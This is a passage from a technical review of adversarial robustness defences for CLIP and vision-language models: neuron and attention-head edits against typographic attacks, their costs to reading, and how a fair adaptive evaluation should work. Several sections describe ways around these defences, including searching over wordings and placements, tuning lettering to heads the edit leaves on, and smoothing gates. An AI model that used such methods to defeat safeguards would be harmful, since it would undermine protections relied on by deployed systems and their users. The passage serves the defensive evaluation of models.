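The random masks were a control, which several of the CLIP edits lacked. They gained almost nothing, so the choice of neurons matters. But without noise, the ranked masks also gained nothing in the worst case. They appeared to add almost three points under AutoAttack alone, the standard test, but a copied attack could erase that improvement.

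With noise and ranked masks, 1.34 points of the gain remain, and even this may be too high. Attacks made for the original network damaged the defended network more than attacks made for the defended network itself. One of them reduced its accuracy to 57.53%, compared with 60.26% for AutoAttack. An attacker with full access could use either kind of image, so AutoAttack must have missed perturbations that work, and a better search might find still more.

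Kulkarni and Weng checked whether their defence merely obstructs the attacker's gradients. Black-box attacks were weaker than gradient-based ones, which is expected if the gradients are useful. On another model, giving AutoAttack more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. These checks make a serious flaw less likely, but they don't explain why the copied attacks were stronger.

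One of the reported gains also can't be correct. With the leave-one-out ranking, the paper reports a worst-case accuracy of 57.88% for the same model, but one of the nine attacks alone reduced accuracy to 57.32%. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that, so the gain is at most 1.2 points, not the reported 1.76.

IG-Defense takes much less computation than adversarial training. It doubles the time to classify an image, while one strong form of adversarial training takes 150 to 200 times as long as ordinary training. For someone who already has a robust model, an extra point or so may be worth running it twice. But the result is only modest evidence for circuit editing, because the useful mask changes with the predicted class and nearly all the robustness comes from the earlier training.

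### Later defences

More recent work has mostly moved away from selecting neurons by what they represent. Amini and colleagues' method, *MeanSparse* (2024), also edits a network after adversarial training, but treats every channel alike. It replaces any activation close to the channel's average with the average itself:

$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

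Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation on the training images, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the band. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.2$, every activation between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1. An attack that only moves the activation within that band then has no effect. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey uses this method. An edit after training can therefore be part of a leading defence without anyone identifying a circuit, but this method too starts from a network that is already robust.

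Several defences for CLIP work at test time without retraining the model. *ATAC* (2025) makes altered copies of an image, measures how its vector shifts between them, and uses the shifts to correct the vector, without removing any components. *Backdoor as Probe* compares eight test-time defences. Its own method raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 60.7% and lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the same method reaches 53.7%, while a competing defence reaches 82.1%.

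Large gains like these need the same scrutiny as the masks. One of the defences in that comparison adds a perturbation meant to cancel the attacker's. Kulkarni and Weng tested it on the adversarially trained model from the table above. Under AutoAttack, the defended model's accuracy was 75.74%, seemingly almost 20 points better than with no defence. Under the worst of the nine attacks, its accuracy was 56.11%, no better than with no defence.

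*Detect and Suppress* (2026) is closer to the typographic edits. It defends robot-control models against adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker places in the scene. The defence suppresses a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with patches, but only when a linear probe detects signs of an attack in the model's internal state. A patch can be as carefully optimised as a PGD perturbation, but the model can represent its presence as a feature, as it can with a written word, so the defender has a specific feature to suppress.

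## What does the edit cost in systems that also need to read?

The attention heads that carry an attacker's word into CLIP's image representation also carry the words on road signs, medicine labels and scanned documents. They respond to how writing looks, and an attacker's "stop" can look just like a real one. A driving system that ignored all text would not be misled by words on a piece of paper, but it also could not read speed limit signs.

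### How much reading CLIP loses

Hufe and colleagues measured how much accuracy CLIP lost on IIIT5K, a collection of pictures of single words. CLIP had to pick the right word for each picture from a short or a longer list. The table shows its accuracy in per cent before and after the Dyslexify edit.

| Model | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.5 → 25.0 | 29.2 → 11.4 |
| Large | 65.8 → 35.5 | 35.8 → 15.3 |
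| Huge | 63.5 → 51.3 | 35.0 → 26.4 |
| Giant | 65.1 → 51.4 | 37.3 → 27.3 |
| bigG | 74.8 → 54.5 | 45.1 → 29.4 |

On the short list, Base and Large lost about half of their correct answers, while Huge and Giant lost about a fifth. Huge kept more of its ability to read than Base, although the edit protects both about equally well from printed words. The search that chose the heads did not measure how well the model could still read, so a search that did might find a circuit that can be edited with less damage to reading.

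The edited Huge model still picks the right word about half the time, so text still reaches its image representation by other routes. Hufe and colleagues consider their edited models unsuitable for tasks that need reading, but recommend them where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of understanding text.

The two later methods from Liu's team protect CLIP better on average, but the team reports no reading test for either. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* acknowledges that muting these heads sacrifices legitimate reading but leaves measuring the loss to future work. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the new methods choose heads more precisely or remove more of the model's ability to read.

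### Why protecting the class token is not enough

A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures. Usually, a small adapter turns the image network's patch tokens into vectors that the language model processes alongside the question's words. The language model can therefore attend directly to the patches that show a written word, so information about the word doesn't have to pass through the class token, which many of these image networks don't have.

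Dyslexify only stops the selected heads from writing to the class token. If the word "iPod" covers two patches of the apple photograph, the edit leaves both patch tokens unchanged, so a language model that receives them can still read the word. Hufe and colleagues describe this as a limitation for systems such as LLaVA, an early open vision-language model.

Liu and colleagues therefore set each selected head's whole output to zero for every token. This stops the head from copying the word to other patches, but it also removes anything else the head contributes to them. It doesn't erase the word. A head only adds to the running total, so the two patch tokens keep what earlier layers and the MLP blocks have computed about their own letters.

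Choosing the heads is also harder without a class token. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues used the first patch token, in the top-left corner, instead. They reasoned that vision transformers often store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own, but did not show that the top-left patch does this in the models they tested.

### How RIO-Bench tests reading and ignoring

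Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, introduced a benchmark called RIO-Bench that tests both abilities on the same photographs. They started from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the text in them, and added questions about the objects. They also made copies with misleading words. Each of the 3,166 test photographs appears in four conditions:

| | No added word | Misleading word added |
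|---|---|---|
| Object question | Name the object | Name the object and ignore the added word |
| Text question | Read the text | Read the original text and ignore the added word |

For a multiple-choice object question, the added word is one of the three wrong options. It is only distantly related to the right answer in the easy version and closely related in the hard version, such as "fire hydrant" on a picture of a traffic sign. For a text question, a language model writes a phrase that contradicts the right answer, such as the number 300 for a photograph of signs numbered 617 and 619. The added phrase never covers the original text. Waseda and colleagues also avoided the positions closest to the text in question, where even a person might not know which text to read.

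Multiple-choice questions count as right or wrong. An answer to a text question gets full marks if it matches at least three of ten human answers. For open-ended object questions, the researchers find the five class names closest in meaning to the model's answer and compute

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[\text{a correct class is among the five}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{the added word is among the five}]$$

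An answer that names both the object and the added word therefore scores zero. The rule may also penalise good answers in the hard version, where the added word is close in meaning to the correct class.

A model that ignores all text can do well on the object questions, but the text questions will expose it.

### Small gains in vision-language models

Liu's team tested the edit on RIO-Bench with three families of open models: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3.5. They used only the multiple-choice object questions. The table, based on the November paper's results, gives accuracy in per cent before the edit and, in brackets, the change in percentage points after zeroing the selected heads.

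| Model | No added word | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 (+0.7) | 48.0 (+1.8) | 46.5 (+1.1) | 38.6 (+2.1) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6 (0.0) | 49.9 (+2.4) | 48.7 (+1.1) | 46.1 (+1.4) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9 (+0.3) | 74.1 (+1.7) | 71.3 (+2.2) | 64.5 (+1.6) |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 83.7 (+0.4) | 67.3 (+2.3) | 66.7 (+1.1) | 60.9 (+2.2) |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 92.0 (−0.4) | 55.1 (−0.3) | 47.4 (+0.3) | 36.1 (−0.2) |
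| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3 (0.0) | 63.6 (+0.1) | 60.7 (0.0) | 50.3 (−0.1) |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0 (−0.2) | 56.9 (+0.1) | 55.7 (+0.1) | 46.6 (+0.1) |

The edit raised accuracy on attacked images by 1.1 to 2.4 points in Gemma and Qwen, and changed it by at most 0.3 points in InternVL. Misleading words lower the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B from 94.6% to an average of 48.2%, and the edit recovers only about 3.5% of that loss. It recovers about 7% in Qwen3-VL 8B. Dyslexify recovered about 72% in four of the five CLIP models.

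The abstract of the July paper by Liu and colleagues describes "substantial gains" on RIO-Bench, but its results show average gains of 0.01 to 1.73 points per model, which are hard to call substantial. The November paper reports similar figures but calls the margins modest. It also doesn't claim that its method of choosing heads is better than others for vision-language models, because the team had by then compared the selected heads with random ones.

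For this control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers of Gemma 3 12B. The figures below come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Questions | No edit | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added word | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Medium | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Hard | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

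On the easy and medium questions, editing random heads worked as well as editing the selected ones. On the hard questions, editing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. Most of that difference arose because editing the random heads reduced the number of correct answers by 20, while editing the selected heads raised it by only 8. The comparison also relies on a single random draw.

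The effect in Qwen3-VL 8B is small but well beyond chance. In a repeat run, zeroing the selected heads produced 54 to 67 more correct answers at each level of difficulty. But the team reports no control with randomly chosen heads for Qwen, so the gain may depend little on which heads they chose.

### Why the edit did nothing for InternVL

InternVL's image network has heads that respond to writing. In one of them, a learned feature responds to typewriter keys, computer keyboards, engraved bottles and stamped metal. But zeroing the selected heads left the model's answers almost unchanged.

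To check whether the selection was repeatable, the team trained the dictionaries twice for each model and selected the heads each time. In Gemma and Qwen, the two selections were identical or differed by one head. In InternVL, they matched completely in the earliest selected layer, but their overlap fell to 0.25 in the deepest, which for sets of equal size means they shared only 40% of their heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* interprets this instability as a sign that InternVL has no localised circuit.

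That may be right, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The edit included the heads that both selections picked, and zeroing those didn't help either. Several heads might do the same job, which would make the selection unstable and the edit ineffective even if all of them were in a few layers. Or the language model might get the word directly from the image patches that contain it, so that no late head in the image network matters much. The team also mentions that InternVL was more robust before the edit. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL 8B was even more robust (74.1% against 63.6% on the easy questions) and the edit did help it.

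### Training a model to choose

Waseda and colleagues instead fine-tuned several models on 16,000 RIO-Bench examples, using small trainable additions to the weights. They trained one version only on object questions with misleading words, which teaches a model to ignore text, and the other on equal numbers of object and text questions. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice object questions and open-ended text questions.

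| Model | Training | Objects, attacked | Text, no added word | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | None | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| | Ignore text | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| | Balanced | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | None | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| | Ignore text | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| | Balanced | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |

LLaVA's reading score fell by almost three quarters when it learned to ignore text. Balanced training gave nearly the same protection and left reading almost intact. This training took 2.5 hours on one data-centre graphics card for the smaller 7B version of LLaVA, so avoiding training saves little computing time here.

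Part of the improvement on object questions may come from a shortcut. The added word is always one of the wrong options, so a model can read it and rule that option out. After balanced training, Qwen3-VL got 99.4% of the hard attacked questions right but only 98.1% of the questions without an added word, as we would expect if it used this shortcut. The shortcut can't explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose on open-ended questions, which have no options to rule out. For the older Qwen2.5-VL, the average score on these questions under attack rose from 26.0 to 53.9.

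RIO-Bench is also a limited test of whether a model can choose which text to use. The added word is never the right answer to either kind of question, so a model could succeed by learning to ignore text that looks pasted on, without working out from the question which text matters.

The effect on reading can also depend on the kind of text. Training Llama 3.2 Vision to ignore text lowered its score on text in photographs from 65.5% to 58.5%, but raised its average on diagrams, charts, documents and infographics from 53.6% to 64.5%. A test on pictures of single words, like the one for Dyslexify, may therefore be a poor guide to how an edited model handles documents.

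The results depended heavily on which part of the model was trained. When Waseda and colleagues trained only the image network of Qwen2.5-VL, its accuracy on attacked object questions fell from 65.9% to 62.3%. Training only the language model raised accuracy to 98.5%, with little change in reading. They conclude that selective use of text depends mainly on the language model, and that defences which suppress text in the image network don't suit models that have to read.

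### Can a gate separate harmful text from useful text?

The November paper's gate mutes a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. A genuine road sign can trigger the gate just as an attack can. The gate therefore avoids unnecessary edits on images without text, but it doesn't protect the model's ability to read useful text.

Liu's team tested the gate on one model from each family. It worked about as well as permanent muting in Gemma and slightly worse in Qwen, while neither had any effect in InternVL. On questions without an added word, neither version changed the result by more than four answers out of 3,166. This doesn't show that the models could still read, because the object questions don't require them to use the text in the photographs. RIO-Bench has text questions for the same photographs, but the team did not report results on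 them.

A better threshold would not solve the problem, because the image network doesn't receive the user's question. Suppose a user shows a model the apple with the "iPod" paper, asks which fruit it is, and then asks what the paper says. The network's heads produce the same outputs both times, so the gate mutes the same ones. Muting them either removes the word, which makes the second answer worse, or leaves enough of it to mislead the model on the first.

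One solution is to give the image network the question as well as the image. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image network that represents either the object or the text, depending on a written instruction. Instructing it to ignore text made it more robust to typographic attacks, which had reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ordinary models to 48.31%. A circuit editor could try something similar without retraining, by muting the text heads only for questions about objects.

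Such a switch would still fail if someone put a false speed limit next to a real one. Both numbers would pass through the same heads, so the model would receive both or neither. Separating them would require choosing between regions of the picture.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) does this by editing the image. It finds the text most likely to affect the answer to the user's question and replaces it with irrelevant text, in two different versions. It then chooses the final answer by checking whether the model's answers agree. The method needs no access to the model's internals. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% across three attack benchmarks and four vision-language models. But when the question is about the speed limit, the real sign also affects the answer, and replacing its text would remove the information the user wants.

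## Can an attacker get around an edited circuit?

The CLIP edits described so far were tested on attacks that weren't designed to beat them. A real attacker may know about the edit. Hufe and colleagues have published their code and edited models, so anyone can download a model and look for text that still fools it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Only the threat model limits the attacker, by specifying what they know and what they may change, for example each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker has the advantage, because one successful attack is enough to defeat a defence.

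Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the network. They broke one partially and six completely, including one that resembles a circuit edit.

### A defence that switched off random neurons

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, also switched off parts of a trained network without retraining it. Their method, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), picks the parts at random every time the network runs, and mostly removes weak activations. In a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, it makes $r$ random draws and sets to zero every activation that never comes up. Activation $j$ comes up in a given draw with probability $p_j$ and survives with probability $q_j$:

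$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$$

SAP then divides each surviving activation by its survival probability, $q_j$, which keeps the activation's average value unchanged. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest survives 87% of the time and the smallest 34%, so SAP nearly triples the smallest when it survives.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) was based on the idea that an attacker can't tailor an image to a network that keeps changing. Dhillon and colleagues tested it on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, mostly with attacks that take a single step along the gradient. They also ran one test with a many-step attack, which they said took much more computation and was noisier against SAP than against an ordinary network.

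Athalye and colleagues added up the gradients from ten random runs at every step, which averages out much of the randomness. SAP's accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

However, the 2018 attack was tested on a weakened copy of stochastic activation pruning (SAP). Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Carlini's re-implementation classified each image with one random run, whereas SAP averages over many. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, the re-implementation had to make twice as many random draws of neurons to keep, so it removed fewer neurons than the original. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen answer less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

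But images prepared against the original network made the network with SAP give the attacker's chosen answer 70% of the time. An attack that ignores a defence should not do better than one aimed at it, so the direct attack must have been searching badly. Dhillon and Carlini therefore ran the images through the defended network but took the gradients from the original one, which reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. SAP's randomness had only made the images that fooled it harder to find.

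*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and found a way around every one. The developers had tried adaptive attacks, but these were incomplete. A strong standard attack is not enough to test a defence, so an evaluator has to work out what that particular defence depends on and attack that.

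### Gradient masking

SAP is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker but slightly altered images can still fool the model. Gradient masking can result from randomness, an operation without a usable derivative, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. One-step attacks may work better than attacks with many steps, and attacks that don't use gradients may work better than attacks that do. Allowing larger changes may not make an attack succeed more often. An attack with no limit on its changes may sometimes fail, even though a working one should always succeed because it can replace the whole picture.

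A fixed ablation does not mask gradients. Let $z$ be the class token before an attention block and $H_i$ what head $i$ adds to it. The edited block computes

$$z' = z + \sum_i m_i H_i, \qquad \frac{\partial z'}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} + \sum_i m_i \frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x}$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for heads in the circuit and 1 for all others. These values are the same for every image $x$, so the gradient is as easy to compute as before, and PGD can use it directly. This makes the edited model easier to evaluate than SAP, since a failed gradient attack would be better evidence of robustness. It also means that the edit does nothing to hinder such an attack.

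The gated edit from Liu's team is different because it switches a head off abruptly when the head's activity passes a threshold. The gradient does not reflect that switch, so an evaluator can use a smooth approximation of the gate when computing gradients, much as Dhillon and Carlini did. An attacker could also try to evade the gate with text that keeps a head's activity just below the threshold, which leaves the head on. The team does not report testing this attack.

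### Does a typographic attack need a gradient?

Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are standard practice, but consider them infeasible for Dyslexify because typographic attacks are not differentiable. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but can't make a similarly small change to the word "iPod". Changing one letter gives another word or nonsense, which could have any effect on the model, so an attacker can't use PGD to choose the word.

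This rules out one way of searching, but an attacker with access to the edited model can adapt without gradients by trying different wordings, placements and styles and keeping whatever works best. Hufe and colleagues cite two papers that automate parts of this. In one, vision-language models generate the misleading text. The other describes SceneTAP, which plans text that fits naturally into a scene.

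Such a search would take less computation than building the defence. To find the circuit for the Base model, Hufe and colleagues tested each head they tried by measuring accuracy on about 100,000 images, each with and without printed words. They selected eight heads, so this took at least 1.6 million runs of the model. Trying 100 versions of the text on each of the 5,000 validation images in ImageNet-100 would take 500,000 runs, or about 20 minutes on the same graphics card at the speed of the original search.

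The search could make a large difference, because the published tests give the attacker only one try per photograph. On RTA-100, the models that Liu and colleagues edited in July 2026 still gave the written word as their answer for 12.6% to 23.4% of the images. If an attacker had ten tries at an image, each with an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{10} \approx 0.80$$

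Tries on the same photograph are not independent. Every word might fail on a very clear picture of an apple, and if all photographs were either easy or impossible to attack, ten tries would succeed no more often than one. But the choice of word matters a lot, so extra tries can help. Against the unedited model that Goh and colleagues tested, "trash" worked far more often than dollar signs.

Gradients can also help after the attacker has chosen a word, because the edited model still responds smoothly to the colour and brightness of the lettering. Hufe and colleagues warn that someone could strengthen typographic attacks by crafting images that draw more attention from the circuit's heads. Such images would do little against Dyslexify, which stops these heads from writing to the class token. But an attacker who can tune an image to those heads should also be able to tune one to the heads that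 the edit leaves on.

### What the November 2026 edits cover

Liu's team did not run an adaptive attack either, but *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* describes which attacks their edit should withstand. They call it "a static defense against a static attack family" and expect it to cover new wording and new fonts, because scrambled letter shapes and real words give similar rankings of the heads. The scrambled shapes predicted the measured effects of muting heads slightly better than real words did, with correlations of 0.62 versus 0.57 in Base and 0.39 versus 0.35 in Huge.

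So an attacker probably couldn't defeat the edit just by changing the word. But the evidence is indirect, because it compares rankings of heads, not the success of attacks on an edited model. It also applies only to edits that mute whole heads. When the team scored learned features on images that carried 100 different words, 69% of the text features in one layer of Base had the same word on at least half of the ten images that activated them most strongly. An edit that removes individual features could therefore miss the features for words the defender didn't think of.

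The team says its evaluation does not cover extreme warping, handwriting, very low contrast, or text that works through heads with middling scores, which the edit leaves on. They may be too cautious about handwriting, since two of their test collections consist of objects with notes stuck to them, and the edit raised average accuracy on both. Digital and handwritten text also seem to affect models similarly. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests physical sticker attacks on household robots, cites this finding from SCAM, the benchmark by Westerhoff and colleagues. SCAM covered 99 models, but their text heads had not been removed.

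In one example from Base, a neon sign beside a boar reads "cauliflower", and in another, a note on a melon reads "pot". One muted head picked out "pot" accurately but only part of "cauliflower", while another picked out "cauliflower" but missed "pot". Liu's team interprets this as a division of labour among the heads. An attacker could look for lettering that the muted heads tend to miss but the remaining heads pick up.

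### Five ways an edit can fail

In the table, "shown" means researchers have observed the failure in an edited model. "Predicted" means the failure is likely given what they know about these models, and "untested" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete circuit | The edit misses some heads that carry text | Shown |
| Redundant routes | Other heads take over from the ones removed | Predicted |
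| Shared components | Heads that carry text stay on because the task needs them | Predicted |
| Changed signal | The attacker uses a logo, a symbol or distorted lettering | Untested |
| Different attack family | The attacker makes small pixel changes instead of adding text | Predicted |

The clearest evidence of an incomplete circuit comes from the Huge model. Without an edit, it gave the written word as its answer for 42.0% of the RTA-100 images. Muting four heads reduced this to 27.1%, and muting 15 reduced it to 15.4%, so the smaller edit had missed heads that the attack was using. Muting 24 heads only reduced it to 14.0%. With 100 categories to choose from, a model that could not read would rarely pick the written word, so the text was still affecting the model's answers. This effect probably didn't depend on the next few heads in the ranking, since muting them barely helped. Liu and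 colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers, so the model may have picked up some of the text in earlier layers.

Redundancy could also explain the remaining errors. Researchers could test this by measuring how much text the other heads pass on before and after the edit. An increase would suggest that these heads act as backups, while no change would suggest that they had been carrying text all along. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu's team reports this comparison.

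Dyslexify's search deliberately leaves shared heads in place to protect accuracy on ordinary images. These heads are a weak point because they might carry a lot of information about text as well as objects. If an attacker found text that worked mainly through them, the defender would have to tolerate the attack or lose some of that accuracy.

Logos are harder to judge. Dollar signs misled the unedited model, so an attack can use a symbol instead of a word, but dollar signs look like letters and may also activate the text heads. A logo without lettering might not activate them. The closest evidence comes from the borders without writing that Liu's team used to score heads. The selected heads seemed specific to writing in Huge but not in Base, so a logo could get past the edit in Huge, while the edit might stop some graphics in Base. But a plain border doesn't look much like a logo, and the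 team did not test whether any graphic could mislead an edited model.

Small pixel changes would almost certainly still work. They do not depend on the model reading text, as Fort showed by fooling CLIP on images that carried the correct class name, and an attacker can still use the edited model's gradients. Adversarial training has a similar limitation. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it holds up against adaptive attacks but does not carry over to other threat models. It would be unfair to reject a text defence because a pixel attack such as PGD defeats it, but the defence should not be described as protection against adversarial attacks in general.

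### What a fair test would require

The developer first has to state exactly what the edit should withstand. For pixel attacks, the bound $\varepsilon$ specifies most of this. Typographic attacks need other limits, because no model could recognise an object if text covered the whole picture. A developer might claim, for example, that accuracy stays above 60% when the text covers at most a tenth of the picture, leaves the object recognisable to a person, and is the best of 1,000 versions the attacker tried. A limit of a tenth would be realistic, because the edits changed a median of 11.5% of the pixels when Liu and colleagues had an image-editing model add signs and other lettering to ImageNet photographs.

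A test should give the attacker the edited model, the list of removed heads and the method that chose them. The attacks should include at least words, symbols and small pixel changes. The developer should report worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30% of the images. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone. If the attacks succeed on different images, an attacker who can choose between them fools the model on 60%, so worst-case accuracy is 40%. The developer should also report accuracy for each kind of attack, so that a failure against pixel changes doesn't hide a real improvement against text.

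The test should run the same attacks on random edits of the same size in the same layers, because the Clarity Score's narrow lead over the best random set in bigG might disappear once the attacker adapts. The test should also measure clean accuracy and reading accuracy. Trained defences and text blurring need attacks adapted to them too, because an attacker can search for lettering that a text detector misses just as easily as for lettering that the muted heads miss.

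If the developer changes the edit after seeing the results, the evaluator has to design a new attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare attacking the final version to evaluating a model on test data.

No circuit edit has met all of these conditions. The traffic-light experiment by Rajaram and colleagues met few of them. The table compares three later methods, including IG-Defense, a neuron mask that Kulkarni and Weng designed to defend against pixel attacks.

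| Condition | Dyslexify | November 2026 edits | IG-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the defence | No | No | Yes |
| Several attack families | No | No | No |
| Random edits as a control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clean accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading accuracy | Yes | No | Not relevant |
| Comparison with a trained defence | Yes | Yes | Yes, as its starting point |

Kulkarni and Weng did the most thorough adaptive test, on IG-Defense. But IG-Defense is not a fixed edit and starts from an adversarially trained network, so the results are weak evidence about editing CLIP. Dyslexify's evaluation lacks adaptive attacks and random controls, but anyone could run both on the published models.
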